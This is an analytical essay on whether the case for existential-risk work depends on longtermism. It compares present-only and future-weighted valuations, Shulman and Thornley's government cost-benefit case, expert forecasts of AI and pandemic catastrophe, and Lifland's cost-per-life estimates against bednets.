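# Does the case for reducing existential risk depend on longtermism?

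## What does it mean to ask whether longtermism is a crux?

Longtermism is the view that looking after the people who will live in the future, including the very distant future, is one of the most important moral tasks we have today. Many of the people who try to prevent engineered pandemics, nuclear war and disasters from artificial intelligence came to that work through longtermism. They reason that human extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future lives, which could be so numerous that even a small cut in the risk is worth a great deal. Others reply that the deaths of everyone alive are reason enough, since people can want to save themselves and their families without believing they have duties to the unborn. If the second group is right, longtermism may be true and still make little difference to what anyone should do about these dangers.

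The philosopher William MacAskill, who popularized longtermism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), has defined it in different ways. His 2020 definition made the future the overriding concern. In a 2022 comment under Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he used "strong longtermism" for the claim that protecting future generations should be *the* key moral priority of our time. He used "longtermism" for the milder claim that we should do "much more to protect the interests of future generations", or that this should be *a* key priority. He preferred to promote the milder claim because he was surer of it and thought that acting on the strong one would usually mean doing the same things. Someone can hold the milder view and still give most of their money to fight malaria.

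The rival view, often called neartermism, is that only benefits to people alive now or in the next few decades count. Some versions also include animals.

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as a "risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction is the plainest case. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, list two more: an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an advanced AI that permanently disempowers humanity. They avoid the term "existential risk" because they find the line between such a risk and a mere turn for the worse in history too fuzzy. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed six billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A world dictatorship that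 nobody could ever remove might be existential even if it killed no one at the start. The word "existential" therefore picks out the wrong events for someone who wants to know how likely they are to die in a disaster, because much of that danger plausibly lies in disasters that would kill a tenth or half of humanity.

### Putting present and future people into one sum

The calculations on both sides fit one formula. For any project that makes a catastrophe less likely,

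value = reduction in risk × (present lives lost + *w* × future lives lost)

The reduction in risk is an absolute change in probability, so a fall from 10% to 9% counts as 0.01. Present lives lost are the people now alive whom the catastrophe would kill. Future lives lost are the people who would have lived later if the catastrophe had not happened. The weight *w* is the value of one such future life relative to one present life. A strictly present-focused person sets *w* at zero, which removes the second term. A person sets *w* at one if they think that a life matters equally whenever it occurs and that preventing a happy life from starting is as great a loss as ending one. Longtermism is the claim that the second term is large enough to matter a great deal or, on the strong version, to matter most.

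Schmidt and Barrett describe a standard case for longtermism with three steps, each of which bears on a different part of the formula. First, people in the distant future matter morally, so *w* is not close to zero. Second, there may be vast numbers of them, so the figure for future lives lost is huge. Third, people today can sometimes predictably affect how the far future goes, so the reduction in risk is greater than zero. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves of 10<sup>14</sup> expected future people if humanity never leaves the Earth, roughly 10,000 for each person now alive. With space settlement or digital minds, the estimates run from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>45</sup>. Schmidt and Barrett advise treating all of these estimates very skeptically. They also describe a more modest "medium longtermism", which looks only a few thousand years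 ahead because humanity may well not last longer. On that view, the expected number of future people would be far smaller.

Even the lowest of those estimates far exceeds the number of people alive today. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the first term is 8,000 lives. With *w* at one and 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the second is 100 million. The two terms are equal when *w* is 1/12,500.

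*Towards a weaker longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, very tentatively proposes giving the near future and the far future about equal weight overall. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and most of this debate has taken place on its forum.) In the formula, this would roughly double the value of preventing extinction, whereas counting every future life in full would multiply it by about 12,500. Both positions could count as longtermism in MacAskill's milder sense, since his slogan does not fix a value for *w*.

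A comparison in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* shows what the second term does. Parfit thought most people would regard a nuclear war that killed nearly everyone and one that killed everyone as similar disasters, and that they would be badly wrong. Matthew Yglesias retells the comparison in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022), with 99.9% dead in the first war. (He puts the survivors at 70 million, but a thousandth of humanity is about eight million.) Counting only present lives, the two wars differ by those eight million. But if the survivors rebuild, the first war prevents few future lives compared with the second, which prevents all of them.

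The formula leaves out animals and how well people live. It handles the permanent dictatorship badly, because the loss there is in the quality of future lives rather than their number. One can stretch "future lives lost" to cover such cases. The first term may be close to zero in these cases, so the result would depend almost entirely on *w*.

### Three questions that get run together

A claim is a crux for a decision if changing one's mind about the claim would change the decision. Whether something is a crux therefore depends on the decision and on what else the person believes. Longtermism may make no difference to the choice of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe this century at one in ten, but determine the choice of someone who puts it at one in ten thousand. Longtermism can also be the original cause of a decision and still not be a crux for it now. A biologist may take up pandemic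 prevention because of longtermism, later give longtermism up, and find that she would continue the work anyway.

People who argue over "the case for existential-risk work" often have different decisions in mind:

- Does the work deserve more support than it now gets?
- Does it deserve to come first among all ways of doing good?
- How does one risk, or one project, rank against another?

To deserve more support, work on existential risk only has to beat what the extra money or effort would otherwise have gone to, which is often a low bar. Yglesias gives the example of a wall at the National Aquarium in Baltimore that lists people who paid to put fish on display. He also imagines a health worker distributing bednets who discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now alive. She would have to convince others that the parasite is real,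 but she would hardly need to convince them of the worldview that led her to distribute bednets.

It is much harder to show that reducing existential risk should be the top priority, because it must then beat the best alternative anyone has found. It also matters whose money or time is in question. Yglesias doubts that the idea of a single top priority means much. He already does nearly everything he usefully can on AI, which for a columnist is very little, and he gives a tenth of his subscription revenue to a fund run by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that save the most lives per dollar. It is hard to say which of the two he "prioritizes". His doubt has some force for how one writer spends his working week, but less for a foundation with a fixed budget, where a dollar for one cause is a dollar less for another.

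Ranking the two projects depends on how the two terms of the formula are distributed between them, so it requires no outside comparison.

A hypothetical case shows how the answers can differ. Ana counts only people now alive, and she is choosing between two $120 million pandemic projects. The first addresses a pandemic that would kill half of humanity, after which the world would recover, and lowers its chance by three in a million. The second addresses a pandemic that would kill everyone and lowers its chance by one in a million. The first project saves 12,000 present lives in expectation, at $10,000 each, and the second saves 8,000, at $15,000 each. Ana's government will pay far more than that to prevent one road death, so she thinks both projects deserve more support than they get. But she believes bednets save a life for $5,000, so she ranks them above both projects.

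Which of the two projects is better depends on *w*. At zero, the project against the lesser pandemic is much better. But the other one also protects 10<sup>14</sup> future people, on the estimate above, and is equally good once *w* reaches 1/25,000. If Ana raised *w* to 1/6,250, it would match the bednets too (leaving aside whatever good bednets do for later generations). So longtermism, or even a weak version of it, is a crux for her on what comes first and on how the projects rank, but not on whether the work deserves more support. With other numbers it could be a crux on all three questions or on none, so the estimates of risk and cost matter as much as the philosophy does.

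### Two meanings of "long-term"

The phrase "long-term" is ambiguous because it can describe when an event happens or how long its effects last. An asteroid due to strike in the year 3000 is a long-term problem in the first sense. An AI takeover in 2035 would be one only in the second sense, because its effects would last for as long as humanity would otherwise have lasted. Present actions can also cause harm in the distant future without a catastrophe in between. Schmidt and Barrett note that most of the carbon dioxide from today's emissions will leave the atmosphere within 200 years, but that 20 to 35% can stay for thousands of years more.

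Longtermism concerns how far into the future the effects of our actions reach. It gives no reason to prioritize distant dangers over near ones, and longtermists mostly work on near ones. As Schmidt and Barrett explain, this is because the most plausible way to affect the very distant future is to change something soon that then persists, and extinction would almost certainly be permanent.

This matters for the common argument that advanced AI may arrive within ten years and may kill everyone, so the danger is to people now alive and longtermism is irrelevant. An early catastrophe would indeed threaten people now alive. Most of today's eight billion people would still be living in 2035, but practically none would be in 2150, so an early date raises the first term of the formula from almost nothing to almost its maximum. It doesn't change *w* or make the second term any smaller. It also doesn't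 establish how likely the catastrophe is or how much another million dollars would reduce the risk, and we need both figures to tell whether the first term is enough by itself. Someone might expect transformative AI in 2035, but put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand and think that money would barely reduce it. Present lives alone might then fail to justify the spending, and the decision would depend on future people.

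The date of the danger still matters to the dispute, but in a more limited way. If the danger were two centuries away, hardly anyone now alive would be at risk, and longtermism, or at least some concern for people not yet born, would be a crux even for whether the work deserves any support. The closer the danger is, the more reason a present-focused person has to act. In his comment under Alexander's post, MacAskill worried that if AI progress slowed over ten years, people who had joined because the danger was near would move on to something else, while longtermists would turn to whatever did most for the long-run future.

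Replacing the term "longtermism" with "existential risk" still leaves a reference to the far future, since Ord defines existential risk in terms of humanity's long-term potential. Anyone who wants to argue without appealing to future generations would do better to talk about the imminent risk of human extinction, or simply about mass death.

### How the dispute arose

The argument from the size of the future is older than the word "longtermism". In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Astronomical Waste*, in which he estimated how many people the stars within reach might support. He concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by more than ten million years. The eight billion people alive today are a tiny fraction of the number he estimated, so anyone who fully accepts his reasoning has little reason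 to ask whether present lives alone would justify reducing existential risk.

This became a live question in 2022, when "long-term" was becoming a brand, with a Long-Term Future Fund, a new FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book. Alexander argued that year that the danger to people now alive makes a better pitch and nearly always leads to the same conclusions. The forecaster Eli Lifland checked the calculations and concluded that prioritizing existential risk does seem to require caring about future people. Yglesias answered that the real dispute is over the facts about AI. MacAskill said that "maybe" the two camps agree on what is best to do, though he personally thought they don't. He added that any such agreement was fragile, because new money or new evidence could easily end it. Yet he also held that a sane world would be doing far more about global catastrophes even if everyone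 cared only about the next twenty years. He therefore thought that people could support work on these risks without longtermism, but doubted that they would prioritize it in the same way.

The debate revived in the autumn of 2025 around *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad for Oxford University Press. The Effective Altruism Forum and the editors held an essay contest on the book, which drew 67 entries, according to *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition Winners* (Tremlett 2025). One forum member, underwhelmed by the collection, argued that everyone should talk about longtermism less because it is "not a crux" for work on existential risk or lesser catastrophes. The forum member thought that trying to make the far future better, assuming humanity survives, probably does depend on longtermism, but that even there it would be more useful to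 ask which particular actions have predictable and lasting effects than to debate the general principle.

Some respondents disputed the claim outright, arguing that a donor who gave no weight to future people would do better to fund malaria prevention or animal welfare. The critic credited another reply to Max Nadeau, who accepted that longtermism is not a crux for supporting work on global catastrophes, but pointed out that it clearly affects how a funder ranks existential risks against catastrophes that humanity would survive. The critic agreed and conceded that longtermism can be relevant even if it is not necessary.

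## Does the danger to people now alive justify the work?

Neel Nanda works on AI safety but rejects much of the moral philosophy that led others to it. He gives people in the distant future far less weight than people alive today. He also has some sympathy for person-affecting views, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people is no loss in itself. Nanda (2022) argued in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* that these disagreements make almost no difference to what he should do. He thought two claims were enough to justify the work: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance.

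Eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance to 8 million, without counting future people. Nanda estimated the risk from AI at 10 to 20%, so he regarded 1% as a lower bound.

Alexander made a similar case two months later in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, which meant that anyone under about 50 might still be alive when it arrived and be killed by it. The biosecurity and nuclear projects that longtermist funds supported were mostly meant to prevent disasters in the next 10 to 30 years. Alexander therefore thought that "thoughtful short-termism" would recommend nearly the same work. Longtermists might care more about tiny increases in economic growth that compound over centuries, or about slowly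 improving a civilization's values, but he rarely saw them work on either except for its nearer-term effects.

To make short-termists and longtermists disagree, Alexander had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill ten billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. A short-termist is then indifferent, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

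By the time Yglesias wrote about this in Slow Boring, Cotra had moved her median date to 2040, and she thought that current research would probably end in an AI takeover unless someone took specific countermeasures. Yglesias argued that if she is right, the danger matters to people who care about their town, the arts, or only their own family.

Yglesias's argument is persuasive to readers who believe Cotra but gives others little reason to agree. Alexander's "short-termists" plan for the next hundred years, which is too long a horizon for someone who counts only people now alive.

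The more serious gap is in showing what the work achieves. One commenter told Nanda that besides a large problem, one needs a good plan for reducing the 1% risk. People in the field disagree about whether most AI safety research reduces the danger at all, and many think that careless action on AI or biology would increase it. Another commenter pointed to Nanda's concession that one could accept his claims and still reasonably think global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem. If so, longtermism might still be needed to show that AI and pandemics are the *most* important problems, not just very important ones. Nanda answered that in practice most such disagreements come down to facts. Neither he nor Yglesias estimated how much a given budget would reduce the risk, and Alexander said only that $30 million should cut the risk of apocalypse by much more than one in a million.

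### A cost-benefit test for governments

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley do attempt such an estimate in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* When the working paper came out in 2024, Shulman was an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The later version is a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*. They ask whether the US government should pay for a particular set of measures, using the cost-benefit analysis that its agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people.

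Shulman and Thornley start from three of Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from an engineered pandemic, and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion people, which is more than five-ninths of a world population below nine billion. Multiplying 1.85% by five-ninths gives the average American about a 1% risk of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident over the same period.

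The measures they propose include:

- **Pandemics:** better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, safer laboratories, and a network that would search wastewater for new pathogens.
- **Nuclear war:** arms-control treaties, and taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert.
- **AI:** research on safety and governance.

The itemized costs add up to $319.6 billion over ten years, which they round up to "less than $400 billion".

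To compare lives with dollars, agencies find out how much people pay for safety, for example from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life in expectation. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of the range.

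They then suppose that the measures lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points (pp):

- 0.1pp × 5/9 ≈ 0.055pp less risk of death for each American
- 0.055pp × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives saved in expectation
- 181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> ≈ $646 billion

The last step applies a discount rate, a yearly percentage that reduces the value of a benefit the later it comes. They use 7%, the highest rate that the federal office for regulation asks agencies to apply, and assume that the government pays the full cost at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. The result still exceeds $400 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, and their share is worth about $517 billion. By these figures, the measures are worth more than they cost even if foreigners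 and future generations count for nothing.

Shulman and Thornley think these assumptions are too cautious. Their best estimate is that the risk would fall by 0.5 percentage points, which puts the benefits at more than five times the cost. Using the $11.8 million value of life and a 3% discount rate as well raises the benefits to $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. They leave out smaller catastrophes and the value that Americans might place on saving foreigners.

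Other official yardsticks give lower values. American health researchers often use a threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life, which Shulman and Thornley consider arbitrary and out of date. At $100,000 per year, they find that a 0.1-percentage-point reduction is worth $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, it would be worth half that, and the package would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its measures would still pass.

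### How much rests on the tenth of a point

The benefit is proportional to the assumed reduction in risk. At $646 billion per 0.1pp, the package covers its $400 billion cost if it reduces risk by about 0.062pp, or roughly a thirtieth of the 1.85% risk. Counting only Americans alive in 2025, the break-even reduction is 0.077pp, or about a twenty-fourth. But if the true risk is ten times lower, 0.062pp is a third of the total, and it is hard to believe that one country could remove that much of the world's catastrophic risk by spending $40 billion a year.

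Shulman and Thornley give little support for the 0.1pp figure. They say a full defense would take more space than they have, and instead offer a thought experiment about a huge set of worlds that differ from one another wherever we are uncertain about our own. They claim that in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, the measures would prevent a global catastrophe this decade, which they call "a low bar". This explains what 0.1pp means but gives no evidence for it. On their own figures, only about 18 in a thousand worlds have a catastrophe to prevent, so the measures must succeed in one of those 18. Their preferred figure of 0.5pp requires success in five, or more than a quarter.

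Nearly $300 billion of the package's $320 billion goes to pandemic measures, although engineered pandemics account for only three of the 18 percentage points of risk in Ord's estimates. His 3% per century is about 0.3% per decade. To justify $300 billion by preventing existential catastrophes alone, the pandemic measures would have to remove about 0.046 percentage points, or roughly a seventh of the risk per decade. (Ord's 3% leaves out pandemics that kill billions but allow recovery, so the true requirement is lower.) AI safety and governance cost at most $10 billion, and would pay for themselves by removing about one part in 700 of the AI risk that Ord estimates. This difference is lost in an average over the whole package, but it matters because a government can buy the parts separately.

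Shulman and Thornley give a better argument for the pandemic measures in a footnote. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the chance of another is about 1% a year. Cutting that chance by a fifth would be worth $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. This is the best-supported part of the case for existential-risk spending because it relies on something that has happened and needs no forecast of an unprecedented catastrophe. It justifies the spending by the value of preventing another pandemic like COVID-19, without counting any reduction in the risk of human extinction.

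The nuclear and AI parts have nothing comparable. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures, and the commenter's doubts about AI safety research apply to their package as much as to Nanda's argument. A hundredfold error in the estimated benefit of the AI spending might not matter when the requirement is one part in 700. But if the research is useless, or speeds up dangerous work, the spending isn't justified however high the risk is.

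### Is the risk really that high?

Shulman and Thornley need an estimate of the chance that a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people, but Ord's numbers are estimates of other things. His 10% for existential catastrophe caused by AI includes outcomes that might leave billions of people alive but permanently powerless. For nuclear war, Shulman and Thornley assume that every full-scale war would kill 5 billion people. Yet Shulman expects the death toll to be lower than the estimate in the study they rely on, though still in the billions. Leaving nuclear war out of the calculation lowers the risk per decade from 1.85% to about 1.35%.

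Other estimates of nuclear risk are higher. Shulman and Thornley cite a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, based on the views of experts and practiced forecasters. Over a century, that is almost a one-in-three chance, about six times Ord's figure, though it also includes smaller wars.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament to estimate the chances more systematically. Some of the more than 200 participants were specialists in the risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on ordinary questions. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists their answers. Superforecasters gave a 9.05% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 1% chance of extinction by then.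 Specialists were more worried about AI, and gave a 12% chance that it would cause a catastrophe on that scale and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe as 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. In the institute's question, a catastrophe meant an event in which at least a tenth of the world's population died, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr (2026) published in Greek.

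AI researchers give much higher and more varied estimates when the question includes disempowerment. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) reproduces a December 2024 survey in which the median answer was 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less, and a quarter said 25% or more. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calling 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

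The table converts these forecasts to a common rate, on the rough assumption that the risk is constant over the period of each forecast.

| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance | Rate per decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shulman and Thornley, from Ord | 5 billion deaths from AI, pandemic or nuclear war | 17% in 100 years | 1.85% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | more than a tenth of humanity dies, any cause | 9.05% by 2100 | 1.2% |
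| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction, any cause | 1% by 2100 | 0.13% |
| Specialists, 2022 | more than a tenth of humanity dies, AI only | 12% by 2100 | 1.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | at least a tenth of humanity dies, AI only | 2% by 2050 | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, 2026 | AI kills everyone | over 10% in a decade | over 10% |

A catastrophe that kills 5 billion people is worse than one that kills a tenth of humanity but milder than extinction, so the superforecasters' answers imply that its chance is between 0.13% and 1.2% per decade. To pay for itself, the package would need to remove about a twentieth of the risk at the upper end of that range, which is plausible, and almost half at the lower end. So a risk ten times lower than the one Shulman and Thornley assume is within the range of serious forecasts. But if Anthropic's head of alignment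 science is right, the package would need to remove less than 1/160 of the risk.

Differences in definition can make estimates look much further apart or closer together than they are. An MIT panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, so we can infer very little from the result about the chance of billions of deaths.

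The forum post also applied Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' estimates, though its author had not checked the calculations. It assumed that each catastrophe would kill only a tenth of humanity, the minimum to count as a catastrophe. At $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, removing 1% of this risk up to 2050 would be worth about $44 billion to the United States. Spending $400 billion would then be worthwhile if it removed about 9% of the risk. The argument can therefore still hold with the lower forecasts, but it depends even more on how much risk the spending removes.

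Some critics reject the use of these numbers altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024, republished 2026) argues that nobody has derived them from a validated model or method. It adds that governments owe the public a justification when they impose costs, and that a forecaster's intuition isn't one. Shendruk objects that no data support the 10% figure.

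This is a good objection to imposing heavy burdens on the strength of a guess. It has less force against cheap measures, since ignorance about a risk is not evidence that it is small, and Shulman and Thornley often need only that the risk exceed some low value. It has least force against the COVID argument, which rests on data. But the estimate that a $400 billion program's benefits would exceed its costs by about 60% depends on two guessed inputs, and a budget office would not ordinarily accept it. The program looks more robust on Shulman and Thornley's less conservative figures, but a factor of five out of the twenty comes from replacing one unsupported number, 0.1 percentage points, with another, 0.5 percentage points.

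### The charge that longtermism asks for too much

Shulman and Thornley have another reason to leave future generations out of the argument. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots" its intended conclusion that governments should do more. If losing those generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then it is worth almost any sacrifice by people now alive to make extinction slightly less likely.

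They say a government that acted on it could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from research with even a very small risk, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and sport to pay for this. Very cautious regulation could also deprive people of cures for their diseases. They call such a policy "democratically unacceptable" because no democratic government could adopt it and keep it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids the problem because it starts from what citizens will pay to protect themselves.

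*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) values halving all human-made extinction risk for a century at 18.8 to 26.2% of world income every year, counting everyone who might live in the next 1.6 million years with no discount for time. (The paper's totals are inconsistent. It finds 35 to 49 extra years of human survival and values each at one year of world output, which would make the yearly benefit 35 to 49% of income.) Even this is far below what strong longtermism could require, because the model assumes that the danger returns in full after a hundred years and soon ends most of the futures that had been saved. By comparison, the paper cites the economist Charles Jones's finding that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is reasonable even if future generations count for nothing.

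The overshoot argument works against a government that weighs every possible future life equally with a present one, but not against MacAskill's milder longtermism. Suppose a government gave future people just enough weight to double the value of preventing extinction. It would be willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same protection, a large increase but far short of abolishing pensions. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that not all longtermists accept the premises that lead to extreme sacrifice, but their comparison between standard cost-benefit analysis and a *strong* longtermist policy leaves out most positions in between.

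They do partly accommodate those positions through what they call altruistic willingness to pay. Citizens have moral commitments as well as interests, and American agencies have sometimes counted them. The Department of Justice, for example, once included what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If each American were willing to give $5 a year for humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges, which do little for people now alive. The authors say longtermists may try to persuade citizens to give more, but in politics should commit to funding only what citizens are willing to pay for. Otherwise people may suspect that longtermists would sacrifice them to the future given the chance, and refuse to cooperate at all.

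### Would cost-benefit analysis achieve almost as much?

Shulman and Thornley claim that longtermists would lose little by this compromise, because a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk "by almost as much" as a strong longtermist one. If they are right, longtermism makes little difference to what governments should do, or even to how much they should spend.

They argue that the best ways to reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, are also cheap ways to save lives soon. A government that used cost-benefit analysis would therefore fund them first, and the remaining measures would be much less effective. They illustrate this with a graph that plots projects by lives saved and existential risk removed per dollar, but say that the positions are provisional and the graph is not to scale.

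They add that each protective measure reduces the benefit of the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and wastewater monitoring would halve the second, so either measure alone would cut the total to 0.5%. Once one is in place, adding the other cuts the risk by only another 0.25 percentage points.

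In the example, returns diminish, but not very fast. A government that stopped after the first measure would get 0.5 of the 0.75 points available, or two-thirds, which is too little to count as "almost as much". The second measure still halves the remaining risk. The claim holds only if the measures that fail a cost-benefit test are much less effective than those that pass, and the only support for this is the list of promising measures and a graph without numbers.

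There is some reason to doubt this. On the authors' preferred estimate, their package cuts the decade's risk from 1.85% to 1.35%, so almost three-quarters of it remains. A strong longtermist government would also adopt the measures they call too burdensome, including a deliberate slowdown of dangerous technology. If AI is the largest risk, slowing its development might well reduce the danger more than anything in the package, even though it would be expensive.

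In Shulman and Thornley's defense, cost-benefit analysis on their numbers would justify spending more than $400 billion. With the $11.8 million value of life and the 3% discount rate, removing the whole 1.85 points of risk would be worth about $30 trillion to Americans, roughly a year of the country's output. A government that believed this could justify considerable sacrifices for the sake of its own citizens, perhaps even a slowdown of AI. If the risk is as high as Ord thinks, the two policies might therefore be similar over a wide range. If the risk is much smaller, the benefits to living people would stop justifying more spending sooner, while a strong longtermist would keep spending.

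The similarity also depends on how little governments do now. Shulman and Thornley put American spending on biosecurity at about $3 billion in 2019 and, based on a 2020 estimate, world spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at under $100 million a year. When so little has been done, the next few measures can easily be the best ones on either view. MacAskill's warning that the agreement is fragile applies here, because each measure a government funds leaves fewer that are justified on both views.

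### Public budgets and private choices

The danger to people now alive is a fairly strong argument for government spending on this work. The US government already spends millions of dollars to prevent one death, and better pandemic defenses meet that standard even if we ignore the far future. The AI measures in the package cost so little that they probably meet it too, unless they do no good at all. Other countries would find it harder to fund the work alone. A country with a fifth of America's population and the same value of a statistical life would gain only about $129 billion from a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, so it would have to share the cost with others.

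A donor, unlike the government, would compare the package with charities that save lives. Dividing $400 billion by 181,500 lives gives about $2.2 million for each American life, well below the $7 million that the government is prepared to pay. A donor who cares equally about foreigners would count the 5 million lives that a 0.1pp reduction saves worldwide, at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each with Shulman and Thornley's preferred 0.5pp. Charities that distribute bednets save a life for around $5,000. The donor might do better by supporting only the best parts of the package, or by persuading a government to pay for it, but Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't show that these options would save more lives per dollar than bednets.

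The package costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each person's risk of death over the decade by about 1 in 1,800. That may be a good deal for a taxpayer, because everyone else pays too. But a person who gave $1,200 alone would buy only about one part in 330 million of that protection. Someone who wants only to survive therefore has a reason to vote for a government that spends more on these dangers, but not to donate or change careers.

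## Does the work still come first against bednets and animal welfare?

Advocates argued that people should work on existential risk whether or not they value future generations. Eli Lifland suspected that this was too convenient, and in August 2022 he tested whether it held for people who place no value on future generations. He estimated the cost of saving one present life by reducing each of the main risks, and compared the results with those of the best charities for poor people and for farm animals.

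| Work | Cost per present life saved |
| --- | --- |
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 per human-life equivalent |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets | $4,500 |

A "human-life equivalent" is whatever improvement in animals' lives Lifland counted as being as good as saving one person.

On these figures, every kind of existential-risk work beats bednets by a factor of at least 3.6, and only animal welfare is competitive. Lifland still concluded that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people, because he thought the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away, similarly didn't consider an advantage of "merely 4-20X" a "slam dunk argument". A tenfold difference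 would be enough to choose between two malaria charities, but it gives little reason to prefer one option when one of the two estimates is mostly guesswork.

### Where the figures come from

For the AI row, Lifland started from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He supposed that the spending would last 30 years, and took Ord's 10% as the total risk:

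- $100 million × 30 = $3 billion
- 1% of 10% = 0.1 percentage points
- 0.001 × 8 billion people = 8 million lives
- $3 billion ÷ 8 million = $375 per life

He wasn't sure whether 80,000 Hours meant 1% of the risk or a full percentage point, and chose the first because it seemed more reasonable. If 80,000 Hours meant a full percentage point, the cost would be $37.50.

Lifland's cost per life for biological risk started much higher. A published estimate put the cost of reducing that risk by 1% at $250 billion. If the total biological risk is 3%, as Ord estimates, this would save 0.01 × 0.03 × 8 billion, or 2.4 million lives, at $104,167 each, about 23 times the cost of saving a life with bednets. The estimate was conservative, so Lifland allowed for the work being ten to a hundred times more effective, which lowers the cost to between roughly $10,000 and $1,000 per life. He used the $1,000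 figure in his table because the same work would also prevent deaths in lesser pandemics, which are much more likely. That is a fair reason to lower the figure, but he didn't calculate by how much.

Lifland knew of no estimate of the cost of reducing nuclear risk, so he assumed the same tractability as for biological risk. But he then used $25 billion for a 1% reduction, which matches neither of his biological figures. At $1,000 a life, removing 1% of the biological risk costs $2.4 billion. He put the chance of nuclear war this century at 40% and the deaths at 5 billion, so removing 1% of that risk would save 20 million lives, at $120 each if it also cost $2.4 billion. Applying the assumption consistently moves nuclear work from the bottom of the existential-risk rows to the top of the table.

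It may not belong there either. The 40% came from a range of 10 to 85% for any nuclear war, but the 5 billion deaths came from a study of full-scale war. If we use Ord's 5% for full-scale war instead of 40%, the cost is $960 at the cheap rate and $100,000 at the published one.

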